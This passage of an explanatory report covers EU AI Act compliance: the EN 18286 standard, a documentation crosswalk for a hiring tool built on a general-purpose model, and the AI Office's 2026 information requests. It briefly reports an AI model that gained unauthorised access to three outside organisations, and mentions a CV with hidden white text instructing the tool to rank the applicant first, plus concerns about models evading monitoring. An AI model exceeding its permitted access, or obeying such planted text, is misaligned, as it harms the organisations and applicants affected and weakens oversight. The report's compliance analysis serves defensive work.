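The quality management standard, EN 18286:2026 (prEN 18286 in draft), came first. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

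The three months between those dates matter for a crosswalk. Smith explains in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that a European standard has no special legal status until the Commission cites it, even if it is technically sound. A company that followed EN 18286 in August had good procedures but no presumption of conformity. A crosswalk should therefore give each standard's citation date as well as its publication date.

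EN 18286 supports Article 17, but providers still have no harmonised standards for Articles 9 to 15, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) is too generous for now when it says the standard "changes everything". It is also not entirely clear whether the presumption of conformity in Article 40(1) covers Article 17, because Article 40(1) mentions the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 17 is in Section 3. The July amendments refer to a presumption for both sections, which suggests that lawmakers expect it to cover Article 17, but a company that plans to rely on it should take legal advice.

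The other standards are still in development. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft numbered prEN 18228, went out to members for comment in May. A mapper can use such a draft to prepare, but should mark it "draft, no presumption" and expect the clause numbers to change.

*AI Act – Implementation timeline*, a briefing that the European Parliament's research service updated on 21 October 2026, reports that the European Commission had not yet requested any standards for models. For now, the Commission points providers to the Code instead.

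A standard can shift the burden of proof to the authorities, so it matters who writes it and whether others can follow the work. The committee includes experts from industry, civil society and academia, who join through their national standards bodies. Outside concern about the process has reached the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who asked the Commission on 27 November to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

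#### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

European organisations often adopt international standards, such as ISO 13485 on quality management for medical devices. Adopting ISO/IEC 42001, which already covered AI management systems, might have saved a good deal of time.

But the two standards have different aims. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, describes the European text as a "home-grown" standard meant to give a presumption of conformity with Article 17, and says that "quality" here means compliance. ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation choose the scope, the controls and the acceptable level of risk, but Article 17 allows less choice. The provider of a recruitment tool can't leave the tool out of its quality management system, and must consider applicants' rights even if discrimination would cost the business very little.

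A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can still reuse many of its procedures. It would need to add the parts specific to the Act, such as a strategy for regulatory compliance and a procedure for reporting serious incidents to the authorities.

Model developers gain much less from EN 18286. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the standard is primarily for organisations that supply high-risk AI systems. A developer could use it to organise its work, but following it creates no presumption of conformity with Article 53 or 55.

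### A hiring tool built on a general-purpose model

Suppose a small company sells a tool that ranks applicants for office jobs. The tool sends each CV to GPT-6 Astra through OpenAI's API and returns a score with a short explanation. The company is the provider of a high-risk system, and OpenAI is the provider of the model.

*TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) provides separate templates for data, models and applications, so that each team documents the part it is responsible for and refers to the others' documents instead of copying them. In this example, Astra's system card serves as the model document, and the company writes the other two.

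The table applies that division to Annex IV, splitting some headings and combining others. It uses the same version of Astra's card as the earlier crosswalks.

| Annex IV entry | What Astra's system card can contribute | What the company must produce |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General description | The model's name and release date | The tool's purpose, version, user interface and instructions |
| 2. Development, including use of other companies' models | A brief outline of the model's training | How it prompted, adapted and connected the model |
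| 2. Design and architecture | The safeguards around the model | The ranking criteria, what the tool optimises for and how its parts fit together |
| 2. Data | A sentence on the training data | The origin, labelling and bias checks of the CVs used to adapt and test the tool |
| 2. Testing | General results and known weaknesses | Signed and dated reports on accuracy and possible discrimination |
| 2. Cybersecurity | Tests of resistance to jailbreaks | Protection of applicants' data, and of the tool against manipulated CVs |
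| 2 and 3. Human oversight | Nothing specific to recruitment | How a recruiter can question or reject a ranking |
| 3. Capabilities and limits | General limits, such as factual errors | Accuracy for different groups of applicants |
| 4. Choice of metrics | Nothing specific to recruitment | Why its measures of performance suit recruitment |
| 5. Risk management | Some hazards to consider | The whole process under Article 9 |
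| 6. Changes | Dated revisions to the card | A record of changes to the tool, including any change of model |
| 7–9. Standards, declaration and monitoring plan | Nothing | All three |

The system card contributes to nine of the twelve rows and completes none, so the company still has something to write in every row. The usual coverage formula would score the card at 38%, which could be misread as meaning that OpenAI has done more than a third of the company's work.

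#### Tests that only the company can run

Suppose the company tests its tool on 1,000 applications from equally qualified people, half of them women. The tool shortlists 150 of the men (30%) and 100 of the women (20%). OpenAI couldn't have found this gap by testing the model alone, because the gap may come from the company's prompt, its scoring formula or the old hiring decisions the company used as examples. A good general bias score in a system card wouldn't help the company explain the gap.

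The company may need sensitive information, such as applicants' ethnic origin, to run a similar test for other groups. The new Article 4a allows the company to use this information when strictly necessary to find and correct bias, provided it meets certain conditions. For example, other data must be inadequate for the purpose, and the company must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias.

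Security testing is similarly divided between OpenAI and the company. OpenAI's jailbreak results show how well the model resists attempts to get around its safeguards, but not how the company's tool responds when an applicant hides white text at the bottom of a CV telling it to rank them first. The company has to test for this in its own product.

#### Information that the company has to request

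*TechOps* works best when the model document contains what the application team needs, but Astra's card leaves several gaps in the Annex XII information. The company can ask OpenAI to fill them under Article 53(1)(b), and later under the written agreement that Article 25(4) will require. Under the July amendments, breaching the duties in Article 25(4) can lead to a fine, so a supplier that refuses to cooperate could also be fined.

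The agreement should also cover changes to the model. If OpenAI replaced Astra with a newer model behind the same service, the company's signed test reports would describe a product it no longer sells. The change might also count as a substantial modification and require a new conformity assessment. Lucaj and colleagues recommend treating each version of the documentation as a fixed record, which would at least show which model the company tested.

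A national authority would normally supervise this company. If OpenAI sold its own hiring tool based on Astra, the AI Office would supervise both the tool and the model, because the amended Article 75 gives it exclusive responsibility for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model.

From December 2027, certain organisations that use Annex III systems, including some of the tool's customers, must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using them. Uuk reports that the Commission is seeking comments on a draft template for these assessments until 15 January 2027. The hiring company's documentation would be a better source for a customer's assessment than Astra's system card, because it describes how the tool treats applicants.

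### How the AI Office checks a model provider's claims

With no assessment before release, most official checking of models depends on the AI Office. The office usually starts with informal technical compliance dialogues, which the European Commission calls its "first tool of choice". It has held them with providers of the most advanced models since August 2025, and can use its formal powers if a dialogue is not sufficient.

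Christoph describes three such powers, which the Act designed to escalate:

1. **Request information (Article 91).** The AI Office can demand technical documentation, Model Reports and other evidence of compliance.
2. **Evaluate the model (Article 92).** If the information is insufficient, or the office's Scientific Panel warns of a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can require access through an API or to the source code.
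3. **Request measures (Article 93).** It can require the provider to comply or to reduce a risk and, in the most serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Before the second and third steps, the AI Office can open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. A crosswalk would need a separate row for such a commitment, because the company could no longer drop it by revising its framework.

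Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed amount is higher only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A provider with a turnover of €100 million could in theory be fined 15% of its turnover. The law firm Wilson Sonsini warns that ignoring a request, giving inaccurate information or refusing access to a model can itself lead to a fine.

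An evaluation under Article 92 could settle questions that no crosswalk can, such as whether a safeguard withstands a determined attacker, but it is less certain that the AI Office can run many of them. The European Commission has set up a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, as lead scientific adviser. But Christoph describes the unit that oversees the most advanced models as small, and cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for model supervision by 2030.

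### The first requests, in August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August 2026. A Commission spokesman quoted in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) said that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received them, with questions about safety, security and how they train their models.

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, based on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, divides the requests differently. It applies the figure of more than 30 to companies asked about copyright, and reports that some developers of the most advanced models were asked about security and safety. Mätzler reports extra Article 55 questions, so the most likely explanation is that the full group received questions on the general duties and only providers of models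 with systemic risk also received the safety questions, but the Commission has not named all the recipients.

According to Euractiv, the safety questions covered:

- how companies protect their models and physical infrastructure, including against theft by people or by AI
- how much access they give to outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

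The copyright requests went to companies that had not published a training summary or had not answered earlier informal questions. A blank row for the training summary can therefore attract the AI Office's attention, though blanks elsewhere in a public crosswalk are often harmless.

The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but Euractiv reports that the law obliges model providers to supply the information. If a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request, and the company can be fined if it still does not reply. The title could suggest that answering is optional because the July amendments use a similar term for AI systems, where a company doesn't have to answer a "simple request" but can be fined for a misleading answer.

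#### What has happened since

The Commission's public statements became firmer in September. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists on 11 September that providers should "get their house in order", and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

In October, Virkkunen confirmed at a summit in Dublin that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about safety incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, links the requests to OpenAI's Hugging Face incident and to an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Commission sent both companies further questions in November.

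By early December, no fine, recall or formal evaluation of a model had become public. It's too soon to read much into that. Christoph notes that in the first year of a comparable law, the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened proceedings against several large online platforms but fined none of them. The groups behind the open letter to EU leaders want the AI Office to go further and, if the answers are inadequate, to use all its powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

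### Using a crosswalk to answer a request

An employee who receives questions like those in August has to find the relevant evidence quickly. A crosswalk with saved passages, dates and responsible staff is a good index to that evidence. The table uses OpenAI's public documents as an example. Its left column follows Euractiv's account of the questions because their wording is not public.

| Subject | Rows to check | Public evidence | What a full answer would need |
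|---|---|---|---|
| Protection against theft | Article 55(1)(d); Measures 6.1 and 6.2 | Encryption, access controls and site inspections | The attackers OpenAI plans for, and the results of security tests |
| Access for outside evaluators | Appendix 3.5; Measures 3.5 and 7.4 | Tests of Astra by SecureBio, Irregular, AISI and Apollo | The time, access and resources each evaluator received |
| Outside recommendations | Measures 1.1 and 7.2 | A statement that experts may advise OpenAI | Recommendations it received, and what it changed as a result |
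| Monitoring after release | Measure 3.5 | Threat intelligence, automated detection and human review | Records of what the monitoring found |
| Copyright and training data | Article 53(1)(c) and (d) | A training summary without the most relevant domains | The copyright policy and the missing domains |

Most of the work is in completing the last column. The partial grades and notes in the earlier crosswalks help with this because they already identify the details that OpenAI's public documents leave out.

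The full matches need more caution. OpenAI received a full match for monitoring after release because a policy was enough evidence for that row. If an employee turned that grade into the answer "we monitor all use of our models", the answer would go beyond the evidence and might be false. Someone who runs the monitoring should check the answer before the company sends it.

Timing can also make it unclear which models a company's answer covers. The August requests, for example, came ten days before Astra's release. A company in that position would need to name the models covered, and it should not list evidence about a model released later under an earlier one.

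A crosswalk can also be too narrow to answer a regulator's question. In November, the Commission asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The twelve rows for Article 55 have no obvious place for this, so an employee who searched only that table might conclude that OpenAI had published nothing about it. The relevant passage from Astra's system card is in the Model Report crosswalk, under Measure 7.5.

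An internal crosswalk is also a record that the AI Office might ask to see. If a company marked a duty "unmatched" in March and had done nothing about it by August, the table would show that it knew about the gap. The company would still have the gap without a crosswalk, so the better response is to add an owner and a deadline to every unmatched row and to record what the company did next.
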